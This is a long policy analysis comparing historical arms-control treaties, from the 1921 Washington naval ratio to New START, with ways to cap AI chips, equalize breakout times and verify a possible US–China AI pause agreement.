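Countries that tolerate Japan's latency do so in a world that already has nine nuclear-armed states. If Japan built a bomb, it would still be far weaker than several of them. Under an AI pause, nobody would have the forbidden system, and the parties with the shortest breakout times would probably be the United States and perhaps China. An alliance might reassure a slower country such as Japan or Germany, but there would be no stronger power to restrain the fastest party.

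The nuclear calculation also rests on fixed physical quantities. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and the separative work needed for 25 kilograms has not changed since 1945. But nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a forbidden AI system, and better algorithms keep reducing the number. Even though uranium can be measured, the IAEA lost track of Iran's stock once its inspectors lost access. A trained model would be even harder to track, because a thief or a government can copy it and leave the original in place.

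Finally, being second matters less with nuclear weapons than it might with AI. A country that rebuilds its bomb two months after its rival can still destroy the rival's cities, which is why Schell thought that delayed retaliation could deter. A first bomb does not help its owner build the next hundred much faster, but an AI system that automates research could widen its owner's lead every month. If that lead let the owner disable the slower party's programme, the slower party could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

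## How have past treaties set limits between unequal powers?

Arms treaties between unequal powers have mostly used one of two kinds of limit. A fixed ratio requires one party to always keep a smaller force than another. An equal ceiling gives every party the same limit, so whoever starts with more has to destroy more. Unlike the nuclear threshold states, the parties to the six treaties below already had the weapons, and a breakout meant building or loading more of them than the treaty allowed.

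### The Washington ratio

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. At a conference in Washington, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building for ten years and scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The US government printed his plan as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921).

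| Country | Tons to scrap | Tons to keep | Share scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 500,650 | 63% |
| Japan | 448,928 | 299,700 | 60% |
| Britain | 583,375 | 604,450 | 49% |

The United States offered the largest cut, but almost three quarters of it consisted of 15 ships still under construction. If all three countries had kept their old ships and finished the new ones, Japan would have had 56% of the American tonnage, compared with 60% under the plan.

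The final treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), changed the lists of ships slightly. It set long-term ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan was 5:5:3.

Japanese naval planners had wanted at least 70% of American strength. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% in return for a freeze on bases in the western Pacific. Article XIX of the treaty barred new fortifications in the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and several Japanese islands, but not in Hawaii or Singapore. Without strong forward bases, the American fleet would have taken longer to respond to a Japanese attack. Hughes gave up little,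 because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for such bases anyway.

Katō also expected to gain from the limits on the American fleet. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that they would make the fleet less of a threat to Japan. The United States had the larger economy and could have outbuilt Japan in an open race.

Many Japanese officers never accepted this reasoning. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition through the 1920s, particularly on the Naval General Staff. The 1930 London Naval Treaty allowed Japan about 70% of American tonnage in smaller warships overall but only 60% in heavy cruisers. The chief of the naval staff tried to get the emperor to block it, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*.

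The ratio also became a symbol of racial insult. In 1934 a Japanese ambassador blamed public hostility to it on the American immigration law of 1924, which excluded the Japanese. President Roosevelt called this a smoke screen. Oh (2025), in *Japan’s Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, points out that Japan stayed in the system for years after that law. Oh argues that Japanese leaders accepted a smaller navy in exchange for international standing until the Depression discredited their whole foreign policy. Resentment of the ratio was therefore probably not enough to end the treaty, but the treaty's opponents could draw on it once the economy collapsed.

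Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for all parties at the end of 1936. Japan then secretly built the Yamato class, the most powerful battleships in the world. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary that opposes binding AI agreements, argues that the remaining parties had by then organized their navies around limits their adversary no longer recognized. But the first of the new battleships entered service five years after the treaty ended, so Japan's rivals had seven years from its notice to respond.

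### More missiles for one side, better ones for the other

SALT I, signed in 1972, included a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The Soviet Union could have up to 2,358 on land and at sea, and the United States 1,710. Neither side had to cut much. The Nixon administration accepted the lower number because the United States was well ahead in bombers, which the freeze left out, and was the only side that had deployed missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets. The United States had about twice as many warheads in all.

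Senator Henry Jackson objected that the American technical lead would fade while the Soviet advantage in numbers remained. Congress approved the agreement with his amendment, which asked that future treaties not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973. Many of its missiles were larger than the American ones, so each could eventually carry more warheads.

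In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 launchers and bombers. These ceilings became the basis of SALT II, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the Senate never ratified the treaty.

The freeze on Pacific bases remained a useful offset for Japan for as long as the treaty was in force, but the Soviet Union could erase the American offset, a technical lead, through its own research. An AI agreement that gave one party more chips because the other had better algorithms would have the same weakness as SALT I, since algorithms can leak or become outdated.

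### Equal zeros and equal blocs

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To comply, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union gained more than this difference suggests, because the American missiles in West Germany could strike its territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles could not reach most of the United States.

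A ban is also easier to check than a ceiling, because a single forbidden missile proves a violation. The INF Treaty still ended in a dispute over one type of missile. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that debris found in Ukraine has since confirmed that Russia uses this missile. The treaty had always allowed similar missiles on ships, so banning the ground-launched version never removed the knowledge or industry needed to build it.

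The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set equal ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each bloc could keep 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with similar limits on artillery, aircraft and other equipment. The Pact declared about 33,000 tanks and NATO about 25,000, so the Pact had to remove about 13,000 and NATO about 5,000. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply.

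The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe entered into force, and most of its former members later joined NATO. The treaty's weapons ceilings were therefore set for two groups that no longer matched the real alliances. A 1999 revision would have set national limits instead, but NATO countries refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

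### The upload problem

START I, signed in 1991, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 strategic warheads each under its counting rules. Both had slightly more than 10,000, so they made similar cuts. New START, in force from 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia was already below both limits, so only the United States had to make cuts.

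New START counted the warheads on missiles but not those in storage. A missile designed for eight warheads can carry four, with the other four in storage. Putting them back on the missile is called uploading, and it requires no new missiles, warheads or factories. Two countries can therefore comply with the same limit even if one could exceed it by uploading far more warheads than the other.

In early 2026 the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2026, *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*) and about 1,930 in reserve (The Washington Times 2026). Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia had 1,796 strategic warheads deployed and 810 stored. Both deployed totals exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550, largely because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. If each country deployed its whole reserve, the American deployed force would grow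 by 109% and the Russian one by 45%.

Neither could do so immediately. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many warheads each kind of weapon could take. The next table combines those estimates with the times Kristensen and colleagues give for Russia.

| Weapon | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 warheads available | Hundreds available | Hours to weeks |
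| Submarines | 400–500 more, or 800–900 at full load | 200–300 more | Months |
| Land-based missiles | About 400 more | About 400 more | Up to several years |

Submarines have to return to port in turn, and planners would want to leave some missiles partly loaded so that a crew could still fire just a few warheads. According to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, some American land-based missiles would need new hardware before they could carry more than one warhead.

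Stored warheads alone therefore do not determine which side would be faster. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that Russia could sprint ahead in a race to upload, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russia probably also has an advantage over a longer period, because it kept producing warheads after the Cold War, while the United States closed its main factory for plutonium cores in 1989 and is still rebuilding the capacity. Similarly, a party to an AI agreement can have more chips than its rival but less capacity to make them.

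Negotiators knew that a country could remove warheads from its missiles and later put them back, so START I limited how many removed warheads could count as reductions. A country that removed more than two from a missile had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a smaller one. New START dropped these rules but capped launchers, including empty ones, at 800, so that neither side could quickly deploy spares.

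To comply with New START, the United States disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. Russia complained that the tubes could be restored. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to start restoring them once the treaty expired. With four or five warheads per missile, the 56 tubes could hold 224 to 280 more warheads.

### Since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump said in October 2025 that this sounded like a good idea, but in January he said, "If it expires, it expires" (Nuclear Threat Initiative). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. An American official nevertheless rejected the Russian offer and called the treaty a bad deal.

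Neither government has announced a large upload. Russia has indicated that it will stay within the old limits for now and reconsider in 2027. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on land-based missiles, but *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that officials who previewed a nuclear strategy review in August did not say whether the deployed strategic force would grow. Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability", according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

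Outsiders now know less about both countries' nuclear forces. Russia stopped sharing data in 2023, and American officials later judged that it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, though they were confident that it had not done so by a large number. Satellites and other intelligence can still reveal whether a country has deployed many more warheads, but each government can now more easily suspect the other of adding a few.

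In November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China rejects three-way cuts because its arsenal, about 620 warheads (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026), is much smaller than the other two. An equal ceiling at the New START level would let China more than double its arsenal, while a ratio based on current stocks would give it a permanent lower rank like the one Japan came to resent.

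### Which settlements lasted?

| Treaty | Limit | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Fixed ratio | 1923–1936 | Japan withdrew |
| SALT I freeze | Unequal ceilings | 1972–1977 | It expired, though both sides kept to it for some years |
| INF | Equal zeros | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew over a Russian violation |
| CFE | Equal bloc ceilings | 1992–2023 | Russia suspended it in 2007, then left |
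| START I | Equal ceilings | 1994–2009 | It expired, and New START followed |
| New START | Equal ceilings | 2011–2026 | It expired without a successor |

Equal limits lasted longer than unequal ones, and the complaints of Jackson and the Japanese navy about unequal limits suggest that equal ones were also easier to defend at home. But six treaties are too few to separate the effect of equality from the effect of the politics of the time. Most of the equal limits also date from the end of the Cold War, when Moscow wanted to spend less on weapons. Costlow, writing about the Washington conference, argues that arms control typically formalizes decisions governments have already made. If so, a treaty may last only because nobody wants to break out.

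New START lasted its full 15 years although the American reserve of warheads was more than twice the Russian one, so equal breakout times do not explain why it lasted. Suddenly deploying reserve warheads would have gained either side little, because the other would still have had hundreds of warheads on submarines at sea. In Gan's terms, a successful breakout was worth hardly more than compliance, so deterring it took little monitoring. An AI agreement could survive the same inequality only if the parties believed that a successful breakout would not be decisive.

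### Does AI have an equivalent of tonnage?

In a commentary, the R Street Institute objects that AI has nothing like naval tonnage to count. It argues that a model's number of parameters is a poor guide to its capability, and that inspectors could not tell permitted from forbidden research.

The argument about parameters doesn't apply to the main proposals, which would count training operations and chips, and large stocks of chips are fairly easy to find. Tonnage was also a less natural unit than it now seems. There was no agreed way to measure a ship's weight until the Washington treaty set a standard that included crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel. The negotiators also had to cap the size of ships and guns, because total tonnage is a poor measure of what each ship can do.

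Tonnage, the unit the Washington Naval Treaty used to limit fleets, was a poor measure of naval power. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies raced to build more of them. By 1941 aircraft mattered more than its negotiators had expected, and Japanese planes sank or damaged many of the battleships it had counted. Tonnage was still useful because governments could agree on it and check it. H100-equivalents could serve the same purpose, although they leave out memory, which is important and can differ greatly between chips with the same peak speed.

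The objection is stronger for change over time. A battleship's tonnage remained a rough guide to its strength for years, but if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same chips would do the work of 243 times as many after five years. The parties would have to revise a cap on chips often or also limit research, which is much harder to count than chips.

The R Street Institute's other example, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, is closer to that problem. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it. Shih and colleagues examine how to turn goals for AI into claims that inspectors can check, using human oversight, technical proofs or monitoring of the computing infrastructure. These methods are more promising for checking a declared training run than for detecting a new research idea.

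## How could caps be set to equalize the margins?

Naval and nuclear treaties limited ships, missiles and warheads directly. Negotiators of an AI agreement could instead choose the breakout time that every party should have, then calculate how many chips each may keep. They could also follow a simpler rule by freezing existing stocks, cutting every stock by the same percentage, or giving every party the same ceiling.

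### Four rules compared

The running example has a large party with 800,000 chips, a medium one with 100,000 and a small one with 10,000. The forbidden run takes 10^27 FLOP, and other governments need 90 days to detect a breakout and respond. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the number of chips for any chosen breakout time:

chips allowed = operations needed ÷ (efficiency advantage × operations per second per chip × utilisation × target time)

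The efficiency advantage is 1 for a party with ordinary methods and 3 for a party that needs a third as many operations. A target of 12 months is about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so a party with ordinary methods may keep

10^27 ÷ (1 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 79,000 chips.

The large party would have to give up about 90% of its chips and the medium party 21%. If the large party's methods were three times as efficient, its cap would fall to about 26,000 chips.

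| Rule | Large party | Medium party | Large party with threefold better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 800,000 chips, 36 days | 100,000 chips, 289 days | 800,000 chips, 12 days |
| Halve every stock | 400,000 chips, 72 days | 50,000 chips, 579 days | 400,000 chips, 24 days |
| Equal ceiling of 100,000 | 100,000 chips, 289 days | 100,000 chips, 289 days | 100,000 chips, 96 days |
| Equal breakout time of 12 months | 79,000 chips, 365 days | 79,000 chips, 365 days | 26,000 chips, 365 days |

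A freeze would let the large party finish 54 days before anyone could stop it. Halving every stock would double every breakout time, but the large party would still finish 18 days too early and eight times as fast as the medium party. A 90% cut for everyone would give the large party a breakout time of about 12 months. It would also leave the medium party with 10,000 chips and a breakout time of almost eight years, far longer than a response requires.

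If all parties have the same methods, equal breakout times and equal ceilings are the same rule. They differ only when one party's methods are better, so the equal-time rule improves on equal ceilings only if whoever sets the caps knows how much more efficient those methods are.

Caps that equalize breakout times would also let the small party build up from 10,000 chips to 79,000, which would shorten its breakout time from 7.9 years to one. Negotiators could avoid this by capping each party at its present stock or the ceiling, whichever is lower. The margins would then be unequal, but none would shrink.

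How deep the cuts must be depends on the target breakout time. In Gan's main example, monitoring is affordable if the response window is at least 6.89 months. With a 30-day response, that means a breakout time of about eight months and a ceiling of about 120,000 chips, so the medium party would lose no chips. The two to three years that *AI Breakout Time* recommends would lower the ceiling to between 26,000 and 40,000 chips.

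The size of the forbidden run matters even more. Suppose the United States has 37 million H100e and China has 3.6 million outside foreign clouds. To keep a 10^27 FLOP run 12 months away, the United States would have to give up 99.8% of its chips and China 98%. If the forbidden run took 10^29 FLOP, the ceiling would be 7.9 million H100e, so the United States would have to give up 79%, while China could more than double its stock.

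All these figures treat a breakout as one known training run. Chip cuts slow research less than they slow a training run. If research has diminishing returns, as Gan assumes, a 90% cut would stretch a 36-day research effort to about 115 days, compared with 365 for a training run. Stretching the research effort to a full year would take a 99% cut, to about 7,900 chips.

### The efficiency that inspectors cannot measure

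Nobody knows how many operations it would take to build the forbidden system, but an error in that estimate would affect all parties alike. Misjudging one party's efficiency, however, would make the margins unequal without anyone noticing.

Suppose negotiators assume that the large party has ordinary methods and let it keep 79,000 chips, but it needs only a third as many operations as they assumed. Its breakout would then take 122 days. If detection and response take 90 days, others would still have 32 days to spare, and a 12-month target could absorb an error of up to a factor of four. The capability gaps of seven to 14 months that Epoch AI found between American and Chinese models correspond to factors of 1.9 to 3.6, so this allowance might cover today's differences. But even if the ceiling were right at the start, a party whose methods improved threefold a year would use up the allowance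 in about 15 months.

The rule also gives parties a reason to hide better methods, because a party that reveals one loses chips. Negotiators could avoid this problem by assuming the worst about every party and setting a common ceiling of 26,000 chips. Or they could adopt Plan A's requirement that companies publish their algorithms, which would bring everyone's efficiency advantage closer to 1 but would also help hidden projects.

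*AI Breakout Time* proposes limits that the authorities could lower at short notice. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authorities might order the strongest permitted model destroyed and fall back to the one before it. If someone released a powerful open-weight model, they would reduce the number of chips that anyone could hold. The proposed first step is to destroy the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Destroying weights could lengthen breakout times without cutting chips, but it could not set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, and inspectors would struggle to prove that no secret copy survived.

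Deep cuts also make hidden chips more important. At present, 12,000 hidden chips would save the large party less than a day. After a cut to 79,000 chips, they would save it 48 days, or 114 days if better methods had reduced its ceiling to 26,000.

### Stored chips and running factories

Parties can reverse a build-down. If the large party stored its 721,000 surplus chips and could reinstall them in 30 days, its breakout would take 63 days instead of 365.

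Factories could undo the cuts even if the parties destroyed the surplus. Suppose two parties each keep 79,000 chips, enough to complete the forbidden run in a year. One has factories that match Nvidia's estimated output for 2026, 23 million H100e a year, and the other has factories that match Huawei's 880,000. If each installed new chips as fast as it made them, the first would complete the run in 29 days and the second in 126. Another estimate by the Institute for Progress puts China's output at only 1–2% of American production in 2026, which would make the two countries' rebuilding speeds even more unequal.

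The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let its governing council limit annual chip production. Factories could make enough chips to replace ageing ones and allow modest growth, but not enough to build up a large surplus. In the example, factories that made enough chips to replace a quarter of the stock each year would shorten the 12-month breakout time only to about 328 days. Inspectors would also oversee the closure or conversion of any monitored factory, because a party could restart an idle factory much faster than it could build one.

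### The price of deep cuts

Demand for AI chips already exceeds supply. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. Replacing the large party's 721,000 surplus chips would cost about $22.5 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, about $31,000 per H100. The actual American chip stock may be 46 times as large as that party's.

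Lost services could cost more than the chips, because people and businesses already use AI that runs on the same hardware. Falling prices might reduce this loss. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the annual fall in the price of running AI models at 98%. But such falls come from better chips and algorithms, and an agreement might restrict both.

The cost of cutting is a reason to stop early. Forethought favours first pausing the building of data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this approach proved unsafe, but they would struggle to persuade owners to destroy chips that had become hugely valuable. One reader discussing the AI Futures Project's scenario made a similar proposal and guessed that restricting the chip supply might delay superintelligence by 15 to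 30 years.

### Moving chips into inspected sites

Neither detailed proposal relies on deep cuts. Both would keep most chips and control where they are and what they do.

Under the institute's draft, governments would have 120 days to find every linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. They would give inspectors a register of these chips, update it every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while smaller groups of chips might have to move.

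The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs above 10^22 FLOP. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, because many of them already exceed the main limit and anyone can download some of them. At the speed assumed in the running example, 16 unmonitored chips could reach this separate limit in about six months.

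Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would take 79 years to complete the forbidden run, so only a large network of them would be dangerous. The 120-day deadline is a more serious weakness, because the large party could break out in 36 days. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version, which would bring in sites above 100,000 H100e within ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They warn that the later stages might give states more opportunity to hide chips.

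In addition to licensing and auditing data centres, or "whitesites", Plan A would require factories, buyers and data centres to register with their governments and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Sites that trained AI would have to publish the size of their training runs and prove that they were running the code they had declared. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare.

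Ordinary phones and computers would stay outside this system. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, too many for a government to use secretly. If consumer hardware approached twice its present level, governments might have to limit its production or require designs that cannot train AI.

Consolidation does not lengthen an open breakout. If the large party expels the inspectors and takes over its declared sites, it still has 800,000 chips and needs 36 days to break out. Consolidation could even make the breakout faster, because chips in a few large, well-connected sites are easier to use together. Concentrated chips would also be easier for a government to seize from private companies.

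The benefit comes from faster detection and response. As in the earlier example, detection within a day would raise the margin against the large party from minus 54 days to five. Scher and colleagues argue that concentrated chips are also easier to disable. If knowing their location cut the response time from 30 days to 15, the margin would reach 20 days. With both changes, the margin against the medium party would rise from 199 days to 273. Both margins would grow by 74 days, so the gap between them would stay the same.

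A single, jointly run site would be even easier to monitor. *5 Plan A scenarios*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, compares this idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory. It warns that the partners might struggle to settle disputes and that physical control of the site would be very valuable. In the running example, the site would hold 910,000 chips. If the small party hosted the site, seizing those chips would cut its breakout time from 7.9 years to 32 days.

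### Closer inspection of the faster party

If a response takes 30 days, inspectors have six days to discover a breakout by the large party, about eight and a half months for the medium party, and almost eight years for the small one. An agreement could therefore monitor the large party's data centres continuously and check the others less often.

The institute's draft already allows inspectors to treat sites differently. Data centres that once trained frontier models might receive the closest monitoring, while military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors. That exemption would have to stay small, because if the large party had 40,000 chips in lightly inspected military sites, it could complete the forbidden run there in about two years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some parties might consider unequal inspections unfair.

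Closer inspection would lengthen the shortest margin and narrow the gap, but only a little, because even instant detection would leave a margin of just six days against the large party.

### Slower restarts

An agreement can lengthen breakout times without destroying chips by making the chips slow to return to forbidden work. Suppose each party can use only 79,000 chips for a forbidden run until it has freed the rest, and freeing them takes six months. The large party's breakout time would rise from 36 days to 198, and the medium party's from 289 to 327. Both margins would grow, and the gap between them would shrink from 253 days to 128. But if the large party could free its chips in less than about 60 days, it would still finish before a 90-day response.

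Slow cables are one way to do this. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so chips with slow connections can serve users but cannot easily train a large model. A party that wanted to break out would first have to rewire its data centres. Inspectors could also keep some chips switched off, or the parties could dismantle them and store the parts separately.

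Locks built into the chips would be more convenient, but they are not ready. Scher and colleagues expect locks that could resist a capable government to take two to five years to develop. They think adding them to existing chips might take one to two years once inspectors had located the chips. *5 Plan A scenarios* points out that an owner with physical access might disable the locks, and that other countries would find this hard to detect.

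A treaty can also regulate withdrawal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require a withdrawing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large groups of chips. A state that complied would have little left to break out with. The requirement would slow a government that withdrew for other reasons, but one that withdrew in order to break out would probably ignore it.

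### Helping the slower party catch up

Negotiators could also equalize the margins by giving the slower party more chips or better methods. If the medium party's stock rose to 800,000 chips, both it and the large party could break out in 36 days. The margins would be equal, but others would be 54 days too late to stop either of them.

Plan A would narrow the gap by publishing algorithms and letting other countries build up compute. By 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Astral Codex Ten reports a forecast that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading company.

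Forethought objects that this would increase the number of projects able to break out quickly. China would also be much better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed. If only the reserves remained, the United States would again have ten times as much compute as China, but China would keep the published algorithms.

Catching up could help stability, because a party with a better chance in a renewed race can more credibly threaten to restart it. But that party's own breakout time would also be shorter. MIRI would instead offer countries supervised access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, which would share the benefits of AI without giving members chips they could easily seize.

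### Lengthening outsiders' breakout times

An agreement between the United States and China would not stop other countries from continuing to develop AI. Scher and colleagues expect that, without global enforcement, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI therefore wants a coalition that controls chips, factories and cloud access. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a similar "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls.

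Under the institute's draft, the coalition would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent computers in member countries, where inspectors would check for forbidden training, though members could ban renting too. Many data centres already serve foreign AI developers. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American infrastructure helps Chinese models to spread. A coalition could let its data centres run finished foreign models but forbid outsiders to train new ones there.

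An outsider's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. If an outsider started with 100,000 chips and lost a quarter of the remainder each year without being able to replace them, it would have about 42,000 after three years. Its breakout time would rise from 289 days to 686. But if its methods also improved threefold each year, its breakout time would fall to 25 days. Supply controls therefore work much better alongside limits on research. MIRI's proposal would forbid members' citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work so that they are harder for outsiders to recruit.

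Smuggling would weaken these controls. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, estimates that Chinese companies and China's military now hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. That sum would buy about 320,000 H100s at the 2025 price, enough to complete the forbidden run in 90 days. If China joined the coalition, both governments would have a reason to stop smuggling to outsiders, and a country outside it would have few other suppliers. But supply controls would not lengthen members' own breakout times, and they would widen the gap between members and outsiders.

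## Would both sides accept the terms?

Caps that gave every party the same breakout time would take far more chips from the United States than from China. A freeze would take almost nothing from the United States and keep China behind for as long as it lasted. Either government might reject caps because of their effect on its rank, even if inspectors could enforce them perfectly well.

Suppose each government scores the possible outcomes out of 100, counting its security, its economy and the risk of catastrophe. These scores are invented.

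| Outcome | Score for the United States | Score for China |
|---|---|---|
| The race goes on as now | 50 | 40 |
| Freeze at present stocks | 70 | 25 |
| Equal ceilings | 60 | 35 |

The United States would sign either agreement, and China would refuse both. China scores equal ceilings below the race because it would have to admit inspectors and hopes to catch up anyway. An American government that expected to win soon might score the race above 70 and refuse as well. President Trump sounded close to that view in September 2026, when he played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

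The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has features of both agreements. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council and would obey the same ceiling on training runs. The United States could no longer use its lead in chips to build ever better models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that loss because it expects superintelligence to endanger everyone, whoever builds it. To Beijing, however, the draft might look more like a freeze. American models that already exceed the ceiling could keep running, China could not train their equals, and the American stock of chips would still be several times larger. Equal seats on the council would be some compensation, given how much Japan came to resent its lower rank in the Washington treaty.

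### Those who would keep the lead

The R Street Institute wants Washington to talk to Beijing but sign nothing binding. It sees value in voluntary norms and in a crisis line like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. It fears that if the United States held back its own companies, rivals would use the time to catch up or overtake them. R Street assumes that nobody can check what China is doing, and if that is true, the fear is reasonable. It applies less to a treaty that would also stop large Chinese training runs and let inspectors confirm that they had stopped.

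The AI company Anthropic wants the United States to extend its lead over China first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens export controls, disrupts the distillation of American models and spreads its AI faster, which might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up or move ahead. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects talks with China to go best when the American advantage is large. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so it also has a commercial interest in this policy.

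The Institute for Progress (IFP) also wants a longer lead, to give the United States more time and leverage. But it would use the official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare verification. IFP would slow only the kinds of automated AI research that crossed a danger threshold, and encourage companies to move staff and chips from that research to safety work or new applications.

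Some supporters of strict export controls would proceed without China's agreement. According to Rhodium Group, they reason that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and that export controls could make China slow down. The American slowdown would then last only as long as the controls worked, and no inspectors would be monitoring Chinese data centres.

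### Would a longer lead help?

A leader two years ahead could pause for longer than one six months ahead and still be in front when it restarted. A lead may also make Washington more willing to talk. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one reason for discussing guardrails was that China was "substantially behind us", according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026).

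The same lead could make Beijing less willing to sign. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column, describes a meeting in Beijing where the columnist mentioned how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," a Chinese participant replied. This is a single remark, but it shows why a weaker party might suspect that an agreement would manage its decline. A public campaign to stay ahead could also draw China into a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

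A very large lead might still result in a deal, though perhaps not the one the leading country wanted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company automates almost all remote work while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if American development continues, and the two governments sign an agreement under which inspectors mostly monitor the United States.

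The American lead in shipbuilding helped in the negotiations at the Washington conference of 1921 because the United States was willing to trade some of it away. This suggests that a government that extended its lead and meant to keep all of it would have less to offer.

### The threat of throttling

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten throttling to win a deal that binds both sides. Throttling could mean restricting trade in general, or only the chips, chip-making equipment and cloud services that China's AI companies need.

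Such a threat works by making refusal worse for the side being threatened. Suppose throttling would lower China's score for the race from 40 to 30. China would then prefer equal ceilings, at 35, but would still refuse a freeze, at 25. The threat could therefore get China to accept a mutual deal without being strong enough to make it accept second place.

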